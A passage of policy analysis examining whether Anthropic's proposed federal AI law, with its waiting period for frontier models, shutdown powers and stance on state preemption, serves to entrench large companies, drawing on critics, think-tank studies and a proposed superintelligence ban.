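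The proposed waiting period is harder to explain as an attempt to keep rivals out. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier. If the law worked the same way, it would mainly hold back whichever company was ahead, while followers could keep using their best models to catch up. A leader trying to protect its position would have little reason to ask for that. If the wait applied to every large improvement by any frontier company, it would do more to preserve the companies' current ranking.

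Companies can also capture a rule by making it too weak to matter. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state AI bills up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the modest bills that matched what companies already did became law, while the strongest ones failed. This suggests that weak rules are at least as great a danger as rules that drive out small competitors, though it doesn't prove that the companies wrote the laws.

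Anthropic has given critics some reason to worry about this. It shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked before Amodei's November essay. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a critic's complaint that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. thezvi thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill. In the essay, Amodei says that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Legislators can test that promise by comparing it with the next bill Anthropic supports.

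Le Pogam also worries about the officials who would hold the power to shut down a model. In June Amodei wanted to limit that power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse) and to protect companies from political favouritism. According to Diario TI, the tests he proposed in November also cover national security, a much broader term. Congress would have to define it narrowly, or a government could use the law against a company it disliked.

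Some legislators think even a strict version of Amodei's plan would not be enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would answer Sacks's objection better than any exemption for small firms, because it would leave the largest companies no protected market in superintelligence. But officials would still need a way to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone finished building one, and a ban in the United States alone would not stop developers in other countries.
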